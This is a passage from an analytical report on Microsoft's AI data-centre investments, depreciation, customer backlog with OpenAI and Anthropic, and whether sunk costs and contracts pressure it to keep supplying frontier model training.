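Microsoft has since reversed course. SemiAnalysis counts more than 10 gigawatts, worth about $300 billion, that the company contracted for in roughly the first seven months of 2026. That total combines leases, rented chips, construction starts and power agreements, and most of the capacity will arrive only in late 2027 and 2028. In June 2026 Microsoft announced a campus in Pecos, Texas, that will add about 2 gigawatts over five to seven years, according to its *Powering the next wave of AI* (2026). That project is as large as all the pending leases in TD Cowen's March note. Microsoft also rented a large Texas data center that OpenAI had turned down, according to Banker's *Microsoft* (2026), a Bulgarian commentary.

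### Whether Microsoft ended up smaller

SemiAnalysis had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts by 2028. In November 2025, Dylan Patel told Nadella that the firm had lowered its forecast to about 9.5 gigawatts after the pause. But Bloomberg's sources put Microsoft's capacity at about 12 gigawatts in September 2026. If they are right, Microsoft came close to the original forecast two years early, despite the pause.

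The two figures probably measure different things. Bloomberg's covers the total power capacity of owned and leased data centers, excluding neocloud rentals. Dylan Patel did not define his, but SemiAnalysis often uses IT capacity, the power available to the computers after cooling and other overheads. Assuming those overheads add 30 percent, 12 gigawatts of total power would be about 9.2 gigawatts of IT capacity. That would be close to what SemiAnalysis expected for 2028 after the pause, and still two years ahead of schedule. Bloomberg's figure might also include sites that have power but few machines.

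The two SemiAnalysis forecasts are easier to compare, since they presumably use the same method. They imply that, because of the pause, Microsoft would have 2.5 to 3.5 gigawatts less capacity by 2028, a reduction of up to about a quarter. That is a serious cut for a company trying to keep up with demand, but it only slows Microsoft's growth. Microsoft kept to its plan to spend about $80 billion in fiscal 2025, and its spending rose afterward.

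### How much the episode counts against lock-in

The pause shows that Microsoft can drop plans for gigawatts of capacity it has not yet signed for within a few months. It is much weaker evidence about binding commitments. If the cancelled leases reported in February came to 200 megawatts, they equaled about 4 percent of the 5 gigawatts of binding leases that SemiAnalysis said Microsoft kept. The leases it cancelled or deferred in March would raise that share, but there is no sign that it tried to leave most of its contracts. Microsoft may have kept them because it still wanted the space, so we can't conclude that leaving was too expensive.

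A similar pause now would leave more of the planned expansion in place. When Microsoft's pipeline peaked in 2024, much of it consisted of letters of intent. In the year to June 2026, its signed leases that had not yet begun more than tripled. Microsoft could stop signing new leases just as quickly as it did in 2024, but those already signed would still add capacity for years.

Microsoft still leaves individual projects. In October 2026 it cancelled a deal worth about $3 billion with Nscale in Britain after electricity delays, according to UDN. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) also describes the delays. Late delivery probably made this exit easier than one Microsoft chose for its own reasons would be.

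Microsoft's decision to give up some of OpenAI's business, at least partly by choice, is more telling. OpenAI was a large customer that wanted as much computing power as it could get. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that Oracle would earn about $30 billion a year in gross profit from the OpenAI contracts it won, or about 15 percent of Microsoft's gross profit in fiscal 2025. Microsoft might have earned less from them, and it may have been too slow to win some of them anyway. But its willingness to give up so much revenue counts against the idea that a company with its commitments must accept every large sale.

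The pause doesn't show whether Microsoft would follow its safety doctrine. TD Cowen, Nadella and Bloomberg's sources all gave commercial reasons for it, and none mentioned a concern about dangerous models. Microsoft also expected this pause to save money, whereas stopping a profitable project because it was unsafe would mean accepting a loss. Executives who regret the 2025 pause may be less willing to accept that loss.

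There is also little sign that the pause slowed the race. Besides Google and Meta, Ontiveros and colleagues listed Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave among the companies that took sites Microsoft had given up. OpenAI went to Oracle and others to buy the computing power that Microsoft did not provide. If Microsoft refused on safety grounds to supply a developer while its competitors had spare capacity, the refusal would probably delay the developer's training rather than stop it.

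## How money already spent creates pressure to sell computing capacity

Microsoft's pause in 2024 and 2025 mostly concerned money it had not yet spent. Economists have a standard objection to the idea that money already spent can force a company to do anything. A sunk cost is money that a company cannot recover whatever it decides next, so it is no reason either to carry on or to stop. If MAI concluded that a new model was unsafe, Microsoft would have spent the September quarter's $45.2 billion whether or not it released the model, so it should weigh only what the release would earn, cost and risk from then on.

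Money Microsoft has already spent can create pressure to sell computing capacity, even though ignoring sunk costs is sound advice. The spending has left the company with machines that are cheap to keep running, lease payments it cannot avoid, and a yearly charge against its profit. Managers also do not always follow that advice.

### Why idle machines are expensive

A hypothetical server might cost $300,000, last six years and need $10,000 a year for electricity and upkeep. Before buying it, Microsoft would want at least $60,000 a year in rent, enough to cover a sixth of the price and the running cost. Once Microsoft owns the server, any rent above $10,000 is better than leaving it idle. If the market price fell to $40,000, Microsoft would still rent the server out, because it would lose $20,000 a year on paper by doing so and $50,000 by leaving it idle.

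In this example, even a rational company that ignored sunk costs would accept the low rent unless someone offered a good price for the server itself.

Waiting to use chips does not help, because they lose value even when idle. Microsoft writes off servers and network equipment over two to six years. Three idle months use up about 4 percent of a six-year life. If two thirds of the September quarter's capital spending went on such equipment, leaving it all idle for three months would waste about $1.3 billion, or 3 percent of that quarter's operating income.

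The rent lost could be much larger. Leaving a gigawatt idle for three months would mean losing about $3 billion at the ordinary rate SemiAnalysis estimated in August 2026, or $12.5 billion at the highest price it thought large, quickly available capacity could fetch. A shortage therefore raises the cost of idle machines. That would matter little if Microsoft refused a single developer, because it could find another customer, but it would make halting a whole class of work more expensive if the machines suited nothing else.

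Microsoft owes $32.4 billion in lease payments in fiscal 2027, whether or not it uses the space. Its interest expense rose from $2.4 billion to $3.1 billion in fiscal 2026, mainly because of finance leases. Switching machines off would lower its electricity bill, except where take-or-pay contracts require it to pay for power it doesn't use. Microsoft does not report how much of its power bill is fixed in this way.

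### The yearly charge against profit

Unlike a lease payment, depreciation takes no cash, because Microsoft pays for a server when it buys it. But depreciation lowers reported profit every year until the server is fully written off, so executives who want profit to keep growing need revenue to offset it.

If two thirds of the September quarter's $45.2 billion went on equipment that Microsoft writes off over six years, and the rest on buildings that it writes off over 15, the equipment would add $5 billion of depreciation a year and the buildings $1 billion. Four such quarters would add about $24 billion to annual depreciation, or 13 percent of annual operating income at the September quarter's rate of $45.9 billion a quarter.

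The two-thirds share matches what Hood reported for the June quarter, according to Microsoft's transcript. That is up from the September quarter of 2025, when CIO Dive reported that short-lived assets, mostly processors, made up only about half of capex. A dollar spent on chips produces a larger yearly charge than a dollar spent on buildings. Assuming buildings last 25 years, the newer mix adds about $12.40 of yearly depreciation for every $100 of capex, compared with $10.30 for the older one. Charges under the newer mix will also end sooner if Microsoft stops buying.

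In July, Microsoft raised the useful life it assumes for buildings from 15 years to 25, which lowers the estimate for four quarters to $22.5 billion, or 12 percent of operating income. The true figure probably lies between the two estimates. Hood expected the change to have only a minimal effect on operating income in fiscal 2027, perhaps because Microsoft depreciates a leased building over the term of the lease when that is shorter.

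The life of the equipment matters much more. Microsoft assumes it lasts six years at most, and Nadella's worry about being stuck with one generation of chips suggests that some could lose their value sooner. If the equipment lasted only four years, four quarters of spending would add $32.5 billion a year.

The next table shows how the charges accumulate if Microsoft keeps spending at the September quarter's rate and two thirds of that spending goes to equipment. The last column compares the third-year total with operating income of $183.6 billion, four times the September quarter's figure.

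| Assumed life | Yearly depreciation added after one year ($ billion) | After two years | After three years | Share of operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment 6 years, buildings 15 | 24.1 | 48.2 | 72.3 | 39% |
| Equipment 6 years, buildings 25 | 22.5 | 45.0 | 67.5 | 37% |
| Equipment 4 years, buildings 25 | 32.5 | 65.1 | 97.6 | 53% |

These totals leave out the charges that end as Microsoft finishes writing off older equipment. Those should be small by comparison for the next few years, because Microsoft was spending much less when it bought that equipment. It paid $44.5 billion for property and equipment in fiscal 2024, compared with $115.9 billion in fiscal 2026. The totals also leave out rent on operating leases, which reduces profit too.

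Microsoft's depreciation will very likely rise in fiscal 2027 even if it buys nothing more. Its servers, network equipment and software had cost $215.9 billion by June. A sixth of that is $36 billion, more than the $34.3 billion of depreciation that Microsoft recorded on all its property in fiscal 2026. The comparison is rough because some of the equipment is old and fully written off. But much of it arrived during the year, so fiscal 2026 included only part of a year's depreciation on it.

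### Managers who keep funding their own mistakes

Depreciation and idle machines would put pressure on even a rational company. The psychologist Barry Staw studied a less rational kind of pressure in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at an invented company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, and the rest learned that another executive had chosen. Staw told some participants that the chosen division had since done well and others that it had done badly, then asked everyone to divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

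Participants who had made the first choice and learned that it had failed gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it between roughly $8 million and $9.5 million. A struggling division may need more research money, but participants who saw the same bad results without having made the first choice gave it over $3 million less. Staw attributed the difference to people wanting to justify their original decision. Researchers call this pattern escalation of commitment.

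Later studies suggest the effect is real but limited. Bruce McCain's *Continuing Investment Under Conditions of Failure* (1986) found that people put more money in at first but pulled back as the failures continued. *Escalation Bias* (1993), by J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek, found little sign of the same bias in marketing decisions. But *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, found that people responsible for the first decision tend to escalate more.

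Evidence from real companies is scarcer. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks for nine years in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997). Banks were more likely to recognize and write off bad loans after their senior managers changed. This fits Staw's explanation, although a bank's troubles may also cause both the management changes and the write-offs.

Nadella and Hood have led Microsoft throughout its AI expansion, so both have a stake in its success. But they cut back in 2024 and 2025, when they were already responsible for the plan. Staw's effect appears when a project is failing, whereas Microsoft's data centers are making money. His participants received bad financial news, but a safety warning might concern a model that was selling very well, and these experiments did not test how managers treat such a warning. The wish to justify an earlier decision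 could make executives slower to believe it, but that is an extrapolation.

### Why the pressure is mild for now

Based on its accounts, Microsoft does not appear to be struggling to pay for its machines. The table below uses figures from its annual report for fiscal 2026. Operating margin is operating income as a share of revenue.

| Fiscal year | Depreciation ($ billion) | Depreciation as share of revenue | Operating margin | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
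|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15.2 | 6.2% | 44.6% | 74.1 |
| 2025 | 22.0 | 7.8% | 45.6% | 71.6 |
| 2026 | 34.3 | 10.3% | 46.8% | 67.0 |

Depreciation more than doubled in two years, yet the operating margin rose. In the segment that includes Azure, revenue grew 30 percent in fiscal 2026 but the cost of providing services grew 44 percent, so the gross margin fell from 62 to 58 percent. Microsoft made up for this elsewhere. Companywide operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, grew only 7 percent, and Hood said in July that headcount had fallen 2 percent in a year. Martin reported that Microsoft offered buyouts to about 60,000 workers in October. Microsoft may have had other reasons for cutting staff, but a company can protect its profit from depreciation by cutting other costs as well as by selling more computing.

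Selling more capacity has not been difficult so far. Azure's revenue grew 48 percent in the September quarter, to $33.2 billion, and Microsoft expected growth of 49 to 50 percent in the next. According to ChannelNews (2026), the quarterly increase over a year earlier was nearly $10.8 billion. That is about $43 billion a year, almost twice the depreciation that a year of capex at the current pace would add. Azure's revenue must also pay for electricity, staff and other costs, but the comparison suggests that it is growing fast enough to cover the added depreciation.

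Microsoft's statement that demand exceeds supply could be self-serving, because it reassures investors, but its results give some support for it. Hood said that Azure beat expectations in the June quarter partly because Microsoft brought capacity into use early and customers "quickly" took it up. A company with idle machines would gain little from opening new ones sooner. While demand exceeds supply, Microsoft does not have to search for buyers, and Azure's sales are limited mainly by how much capacity it can build or rent.

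Microsoft's cash position is also stronger than its rivals'. Its free cash flow in the September quarter was $18.6 billion, down 28 percent from a year earlier but more than double what analysts expected. It repaid $4.85 billion of debt. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative, and Meta's had turned negative.

Free cash flow slightly overstates how much money is left after investment, because it subtracts cash spending on property and equipment but not finance leases. Subtracting the September quarter's $7.4 billion of finance leases would still leave about $11 billion. Lower taxes may also have raised free cash flow. US law lets companies deduct the cost of much new equipment at once, and Microsoft's current federal tax charge fell from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion in fiscal 2026. If Microsoft stopped buying equipment, it would lose those early deductions and its tax bill would probably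 rise. This gives it a small reason to keep buying equipment, but hardly any reason to build a more capable model.

The difference from Alphabet and Meta matters because a company that borrows to build data centers has more reason to fill them quickly than one that spends its own profits. It must repay its lenders on time, even in a bad year, and may need to borrow again to finish building. CNA reported recent financial stress at CoreWeave and record prices for insurance against a Meta default, while the cost of insuring Microsoft's debt remained the lowest among the largest technology companies. If spending forces any company to sell computing power regardless of the consequences, that company is more likely to be a heavily indebted neocloud than Microsoft.

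Pressure from shareholders is harder to interpret. Alphabet's cloud sales doubled in the September quarter, but its shares fell because investors disliked how much it was spending. Microsoft's stock fell earlier in 2026 over similar worries. Investors who react this way want the existing data centers to earn money, but they also want the company to build fewer new ones, which would slow the race.

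### What Nadella meant by "keep funding"

Nadella linked sales to spending in his November 2025 interview with Patel, while explaining why Microsoft did not want to build only for training. He said Microsoft had expanded the training capacity available for OpenAI's models about tenfold every 18 months and needed to stay on that path, but also had to serve the models to customers around the world. "The rate of monetization is what will then allow us to keep funding," he said.

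Monetization here means turning models into revenue. A model earns nothing during training, but once customers use it, their payments help buy the next, larger set of machines. Nadella connected today's sales to a plan for ever more training capacity, which supports the argument that Microsoft is in a race more directly than the depreciation figures do.

But the pressure he described comes from what Microsoft wants to build next. If it gave up expanding its training capacity tenfold every 18 months, it would need less new revenue, and the depreciation on existing machines would eventually end. Disappointing sales can also slow Microsoft down by leaving less money for the next expansion, whereas lock-in would require it to keep expanding anyway.

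Nadella said computing capacity should generally follow demand, and that a company may build early only if it has a credible plan for selling the capacity. He made an exception for research computing, which he said a company should treat as a research expense and scale up before the need for it is widely accepted. MAI's training therefore does not have to pay for itself at once, so it is less exposed to pressure from sales, and Microsoft could cut it without leaving customers unserved. Research and development expense, which includes the cost of training AI and the depreciation of research equipment, rose by $3.1 billion in fiscal 2026, while total depreciation rose by $12.3 billion, so most of the new equipment probably serves customers.

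### If demand fell

Microsoft's position is comfortable now, but it depends on demand that could weaken. Hood has said Microsoft would respond by buying fewer chips, but depreciation on the chips it already owns would continue for up to six years. In October 2025 she said that Microsoft buys short-lived equipment to match the length of its customers' contracts, CRN Asia reported. A close match would limit the damage, but the average length of all Microsoft's contracted revenue was only 2.3 years in June 2026. That average includes business software, and Microsoft does not give a separate figure for AI chips. Still, it suggests that many customers could leave well before the equipment wears out.

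If Microsoft spent at the September quarter's rate for three more years, its yearly depreciation would rise by $67.5 billion. If the new equipment earned only enough to cover its running costs, that depreciation would cut operating income from $183.6 billion to about $116 billion, slightly more than in fiscal 2024.

In a harsher case, the segment that includes Azure would also only break even on its existing business. The rest of Microsoft earned $98.3 billion of operating income in fiscal 2026, so subtracting the $67.5 billion would leave about $31 billion. Leases that have not yet begun could take most of that, leaving Microsoft with almost no profit, although the $67.5 billion already includes some of them. Profit would fall that far only after several more years of heavy spending and a collapse in cloud computing, and only if Microsoft failed to slow its purchases in time.

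Long before then, Microsoft could suspend its share buybacks, which cost $22.3 billion in fiscal 2026. It could also write off the failed equipment, taking the remaining cost as a single loss instead of spreading it over several years. The California bank study suggests that new executives would do this more readily than the ones who had bought the machines. A write-off would end the depreciation but would not make the machines more expensive to run, so Microsoft would still have a reason to rent them out at low prices.

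In a slump, the cost of refusing a customer would depend on how far prices had fallen. Turning away the hypothetical server's only customer would cost $5,000 a year if rent had dropped to $15,000, and $30,000 if it had dropped to $40,000. In a shortage, rent might be $80,000, but refusing a customer would cost almost nothing because another would be waiting. The pressure on Microsoft to accept a customer it considered unsafe would therefore be greatest in a mild downturn, when buyers had become hard to replace but were still paying well above the cost of running the machines. Microsoft has not yet faced those conditions in the current AI boom, so its recent conduct is weak evidence of what it would do then.

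## What Microsoft owes OpenAI, Anthropic and other customers

Microsoft has already sold much of the capacity it is building. Its remaining performance obligation (RPO) was $677 billion at the end of September 2026, about twice its revenue for fiscal 2026. The figure includes only what customers have firmly agreed to buy, so it excludes hourly server rentals that customers can stop at any time. Every contract in the total obliges the customer to pay and Microsoft to provide the service.

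### How the backlog grew

RPO rose 73 percent in the year to September 2026, and more than four fifths of the increase came in one quarter, when OpenAI signed a very large contract. The last clear figure for OpenAI's share is about 45 percent in December 2025, which Hood gave on the January earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft Backlog Hits $627B, Azure Growth Steady at 39%, AI Revenue Soars*, on the summary site Rallies, gives the same share for March 2026, though it may have repeated December's figure.

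The totals below come from Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, except the last, which is from AlphaSense.

| End of | RPO ($ billion) | Change over the quarter ($ billion) | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 392 | +24 | – |
| December 2025 | 625 | +233 | About 45% (Microsoft) |
| March 2026 | 627 | +2 | 45% (Rallies) |
| June 2026 | 678 | +51 | Roughly 32% to 42% (estimate) |
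| September 2026 | 677 | −1 | – |

The June estimate rests on two remarks Hood made on the July call. She said that RPO excluding OpenAI had grown 25 percent in a year. Total RPO was $368 billion in June 2025, so other customers' contracts were worth at most $460 billion a year later, which leaves at least $218 billion for OpenAI. She also said that all the growth since March came from customers other than frontier model companies, so OpenAI's part probably did not rise above its March level, which was about $282 billion if Rallies is right.

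The average length of these contracts rose from about two years in September 2025 to two and a half in December, then fell to 2.3 by June 2026. When Moerdler asked in January about the gap between that average and the life of Microsoft's servers, Hood said that short business software contracts pull the average down. Contracts for GPUs, including those of some of Microsoft's largest customers, "are sold for the entire useful life of the GPU", she said.

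The change in the average gives her answer some support. If every other contract still averaged two years in December, OpenAI's must have averaged about three to raise the overall average to two and a half. A contract delivered evenly over six years has an average wait of three years, so the numbers fit a six-year deal if Microsoft measures duration this way. The largest AI developers are therefore probably bound until the equipment wears out.

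The backlog is close in size to the $743.8 billion that Microsoft, as of June, was committed to paying suppliers, landlords and lenders. About 30 percent of the backlog, or $203 billion, was due to become revenue within a year, compared with $241.9 billion of payments due over the same period. The orders and payments don't correspond exactly, because much of the backlog is for office software, which needs relatively little computing, and Microsoft will also make sales it has not yet contracted. Still, the comparison supports Hood's claim that Microsoft is building to meet its orders.

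### The agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI's large contract was part of the October 2025 deal in which it became a for-profit company. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI had agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services and that Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's computing provider. That right let Microsoft take on new computing work for OpenAI before another provider got it. If Microsoft declined, OpenAI could go elsewhere, so Microsoft lost little power to hold OpenAI back when it gave up the right.

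Microsoft may have been glad to give up supplying all of OpenAI's computing. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending and hoped eventually to add $1 trillion a year, far more than Microsoft would want on its balance sheet. The deal gave Microsoft a large but fixed share of that work. Earlier in 2025, Microsoft had already let other providers take on some of OpenAI's training.

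The agreement also lets Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) alone or with other partners, according to w.media's *OpenAI formalizes path to for-profit recapitalization, updates partnership with Microsoft*. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI has been declared, the models must stay under a limit on computing power. OpenAI described that limit as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so it was unlikely to hold MAI back at first. These terms removed an obstacle to Microsoft racing as a developer, but they don't require MAI to train anything.

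The two companies loosened the arrangement again in April 2026. OpenAI can now serve all its products through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026), whereas the October agreement had kept its API products, the models that other companies build into their own software, on Azure alone. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's technology, but the license is no longer exclusive. The $250 billion commitment appears to have survived, since CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, still listed it when reporting on Microsoft's annual accounts.

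Nadella had said he did not want Microsoft to be "a hoster for one company", but within weeks of the October deal OpenAI made up nearly half of Microsoft's backlog. OpenAI's share of revenue is much smaller. It brought in $24.1 billion in fiscal 2026, about 7 percent of Microsoft's total, and about $10 billion in the September quarter, or 11 percent. At that quarter's rate of about $40 billion a year, Microsoft would need five to seven years to deliver what OpenAI had on order in June. That is a minimum, because the revenue includes payments OpenAI makes to Microsoft out of its own sales, which don't reduce the order.

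When Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, asked about this exposure in January, Hood pointed to the other 55 percent of the backlog. That portion was worth about $350 billion, had grown 28 percent in a year, and was, she said, larger and more diversified than most competitors' backlogs. Microsoft has also turned down some work. In October 2025, Nadella said that "each time we say no", he felt better the day after, CRN Asia reported.

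### Anthropic's smaller commitment

In a joint announcement with Microsoft and Nvidia in November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing capacity and to contract for up to a gigawatt more. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Amazon was still Anthropic's main training partner at the time.

Anthropic's $30 billion commitment is about 4 percent of Microsoft's backlog, so Microsoft depends on Anthropic far less than on OpenAI. In January, Hood cited the commitment as one reason new bookings had more than tripled, but she didn't give a separate figure for it.

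Microsoft supplies two developers that are racing each other, and it profits when either does well. It recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the June quarter, and it still owned about 24 percent of OpenAI in September. Supplying both makes Microsoft less dependent on either, but its machines may also be helping to determine how fast both develop AI.

### Whether Microsoft could refuse a developer

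Even if MAI shut down, Microsoft would still owe OpenAI more than $200 billion of computing services, so its contracts alone could keep it racing as a supplier. A safety doctrine that covered only Microsoft's own models would not affect those contracts.

The published contract terms do not require OpenAI to train new models with the Azure services it has bought. It could use most of them to run ChatGPT, and it has other places to train, although running existing models also helps to pay for new ones. Microsoft does not report how much of the work it hosts for OpenAI is training, so outsiders cannot tell how much racing the backlog pays for.

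It is harder to establish whether Microsoft could withhold capacity from a customer whose model it thought dangerous, because the full contracts are private. The closest published term is a clause in the April revision, under which OpenAI's products must ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Microsoft might use that clause to decline to host a product it considered unsafe, although the wording seems to require Microsoft to be both unable and unwilling to support it. Even then, OpenAI could launch the product on another cloud, and the clause would not release Microsoft from supplying computing power it has already sold.

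Microsoft may suspend cloud customers who violate its Acceptable Use Policy, which forbids them to break the law, gain unauthorized access to other systems or rely on a service where its failure could cause death or serious injury. A developer whose AI agents broke into another company's computers might violate the rule on unauthorized access. None of these rules clearly covers a developer who is training a model that may prove hard to control but has not yet harmed anyone. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services is aimed mainly at customers who use models Microsoft offers, not at laboratories that rent machines to train their own.

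Microsoft has enforced such rules against an important customer. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Azure to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Smith told employees that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The case shows that Microsoft will sometimes give up business on ethical grounds, but the sums were tiny compared with OpenAI's contract. Microsoft's terms also already prohibited this use, and the company acted after press reports and protests by employees.

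If Microsoft had no right to refuse, it could still break the contract and pay damages. Its standard customer agreement generally limits these to about a year's fees. If OpenAI's contract has a similar limit, which is a guess, Microsoft would owe at most about $40 billion at the September quarter's pace, a little less than its operating income for that quarter. It would also lose the rest of the contract, though in a shortage it could sell the same capacity to others. This would be very expensive but would not threaten the company's survival, so Microsoft could still refuse.

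Microsoft has more freedom with capacity it has not yet sold. Hood said in January that new chips go first to Microsoft's own Copilot products, then to research, and that Azure customers get what is left. She said Azure would have grown more than 40 percent in the December quarter, rather than the reported 39 percent, if it had received all the GPUs that arrived in the second half of 2025. Microsoft accepted slower cloud growth and a fall in its share price to keep chips for itself. This is evidence that it does not have to sell every machine it can, although some of the chips went to the researchers who build its own models.

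### Who pays when a developer pauses

A long contract can also make Microsoft less likely to race. If a customer has agreed to pay for a chip until it wears out, Microsoft does not need a more capable model to keep earning money from that chip. Microsoft gets this protection from take-or-pay contracts, which charge for idle capacity too, but not from pay-for-use contracts.

Suppose a developer rents a gigawatt of Microsoft's AI capacity for training at SemiAnalysis's ordinary rate, about $3 billion for three months, and then pauses training for those three months because of a safety concern. If Microsoft switched the machines off, it would save only about $0.1 billion in electricity, assuming power costs $60 per megawatt-hour.

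| Contract and use of the machines | Developer pays ($ billion) | Other customers pay ($ billion) | Effect on Microsoft's profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay, idle for three months | 3.0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Pay-for-use, idle for three months | 0 | 0 | −2.9 |
| Pay-for-use, rented out after one month at the full price | 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Pay-for-use, rented out after one month at half price | 0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

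The worst of these results would cost Microsoft about 6 percent of its operating income for the September quarter. Under a take-or-pay contract, it would lose nothing immediately, and it might earn more by renting the idle machines to someone else if the contract allowed that. The pause could still reduce Microsoft's later income if it delayed a product, because Microsoft receives part of OpenAI's revenue and owns part of the company.

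Large Azure customers often make a third kind of commitment, to spend a fixed sum over several years, and Microsoft bills them for any shortfall at the end. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment may work this way. If so, a three-month pause would mostly delay the payments. If computing capacity were scarce during the pause, Microsoft could rent the machines to others. If demand were weak, the machines might stand idle, but Microsoft would have spare capacity when the developer returned to spend the rest of its commitment. Microsoft would lose most if demand were weak during the pause and capacity were scarce afterward, because the delayed work would then take up machines that other customers wanted.

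Pausing for three months would save the developer $3 billion under pay-for-use, but under take-or-pay it would save nothing and the developer would lose the use of machines it was still paying for. So take-or-pay, which best protects Microsoft from a pause, also gives the developer the least financial reason to pause. It shifts some of the pressure to race from Microsoft to a company that is closer to the frontier and much less able to absorb the cost.

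OpenAI's contracts are probably closer to take-or-pay, because business that a customer could drop at any time would not count toward RPO. Recent revenue is consistent with this. Microsoft took in about $10 billion from OpenAI in the September quarter, well above the fiscal 2026 quarterly average of $6 billion, even though OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September. This evidence is inconclusive because the pauses were short and partial, and some of the affected work may have been running on other companies' machines.

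Under all of these contracts, a customer owes nothing for capacity that Microsoft refuses to deliver. A three-month safety pause by OpenAI might cost Microsoft almost nothing, but if Microsoft refused to supply OpenAI for the same period, it would lose the revenue and possibly owe damages.

The protection also fails if the customer cannot pay. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* used Microsoft's accounts to estimate OpenAI's loss for the September quarter of 2025. OpenAI has also promised money to many other suppliers. If the $1.4 trillion in commitments that Axios reported includes the Azure contract, Microsoft's share is less than a fifth. Microsoft's quarterly filing shows that OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion for past transactions at the end of September 2026, up from $6 billion in June. The balance is about two months' revenue from OpenAI, which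 is not alarming for a business customer. Microsoft reports RPO after subtracting reserves, so it may already have allowed for some customers failing to pay, but it gives no amount for OpenAI.

OpenAI would be most likely to default on its contract after a general fall in demand for AI. Microsoft would need the contract then, because it would also struggle to find other tenants.

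## Whether the Fairwater sites must be used to train ever stronger models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts require Microsoft to supply computing power, but they do not require anyone to make AI more capable. The lock-in argument therefore needs its third premise, that Microsoft can sell its capacity only if models keep improving. Most of Microsoft's data centers are easy counterexamples, because they run databases, email and business software. Fairwater is a much harder case, because Microsoft designed this group of sites to train the largest models. If even Fairwater could cover its costs without that work, little of Microsoft's capacity would depend on it.

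### What Microsoft built in Wisconsin and Atlanta

Microsoft unveiled the design in September 2025 at Mount Pleasant, the Wisconsin village where it had paused later phases of construction. The site has three buildings with 1.2 million square feet of floor space on 315 acres, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025). In Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin*, Smith gave the cost as $3.3 billion and promised another $4 billion for a second data center of similar size, for a total of $7.3 billion. He presented the site as a place to create AI as well as run it.

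The first data center began operating in April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) declared it fully operational on 23 June. Builders are now putting up the steel frame of the second, which is due in 2028. In January 2026 Microsoft received permission for 15 more buildings on the campus, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews, but a permit does not commit it to building them.

The $7.3 billion probably leaves out most of the chips. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that each Fairwater has one building with more than 150,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, drawing about 300 megawatts, and a 48-megawatt building for ordinary processors and storage. Their combined power is close to the 337.6 megawatts given in CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says*. Spread over 150,000 chips, $3.3 billion is $22,000 per chip, which is probably less than the chips alone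 would cost.

The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025 and has the same basic design. Another Fairwater is under construction nearby. All the Fairwaters will total more than 2 gigawatts of capacity, according to Dwarkesh Patel, who toured the Atlanta site with Nadella and Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud and AI business.

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together much more closely than ordinary cloud work does. Each chip processes a slice of the training data, shares its results with all the others, and waits until they have updated the model together, so one slow connection can leave every chip idle. Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, said in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that training now takes more than one or two data centers. Microsoft says it put the sites so far apart because of the availability of land and power.

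Fairwater connects chips at three levels. In each rack, 72 chips share memory and behave much like one large processor. A single network joins all the racks in the building, which has two floors to keep the cables short. A private fiber-optic network, which Microsoft calls the AI WAN, links the sites so that Wisconsin and Atlanta can work on the same training run.

### What the sites would lose without large training runs

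The economist Oliver Williamson used the term asset specificity for how much value an asset loses when it goes to its next-best use or user. A delivery van has low specificity because any courier could use it, but a mold for one car model's door has high specificity because it is scrap to everyone else. If a machine earns $100 a year in its present job and could earn $70 in another, the owner loses $30 a year when the present job ends. The fungible capacity that Nadella wanted has low specificity.

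The chips have low specificity because the same GB200 can train a model or serve it to customers. Serving a model also doesn't require the whole building. Each rack has 14 terabytes of shared memory. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so one rack could run the whole model with plenty of memory left for customers' requests. Even a model with 100 trillion parameters, roughly the smallest that Microsoft has in mind when it discusses training across linked sites, would need only about eight of the Wisconsin building's roughly 2,000 racks.

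The network between the racks would lose much more. It exists so that all the chips can work on one job, and customers' requests would rarely need it, though some smaller training jobs would still use parts of it. The private links between sites carry AI work and are not shared with the general cloud, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft could still use them to move data and customers' work from a busy site to a quieter one.

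Some of the power equipment is also there for very large jobs. When tens of thousands of chips calculate and then pause in unison to exchange results, the site's electricity demand rises and falls sharply. Guthrie's *Infinite scale* (Microsoft, 2025) describes three remedies: filler work during lulls, chips that limit their own power use, and on-site energy storage. Serving customers' requests should cause smaller swings because the requests arrive at different times.

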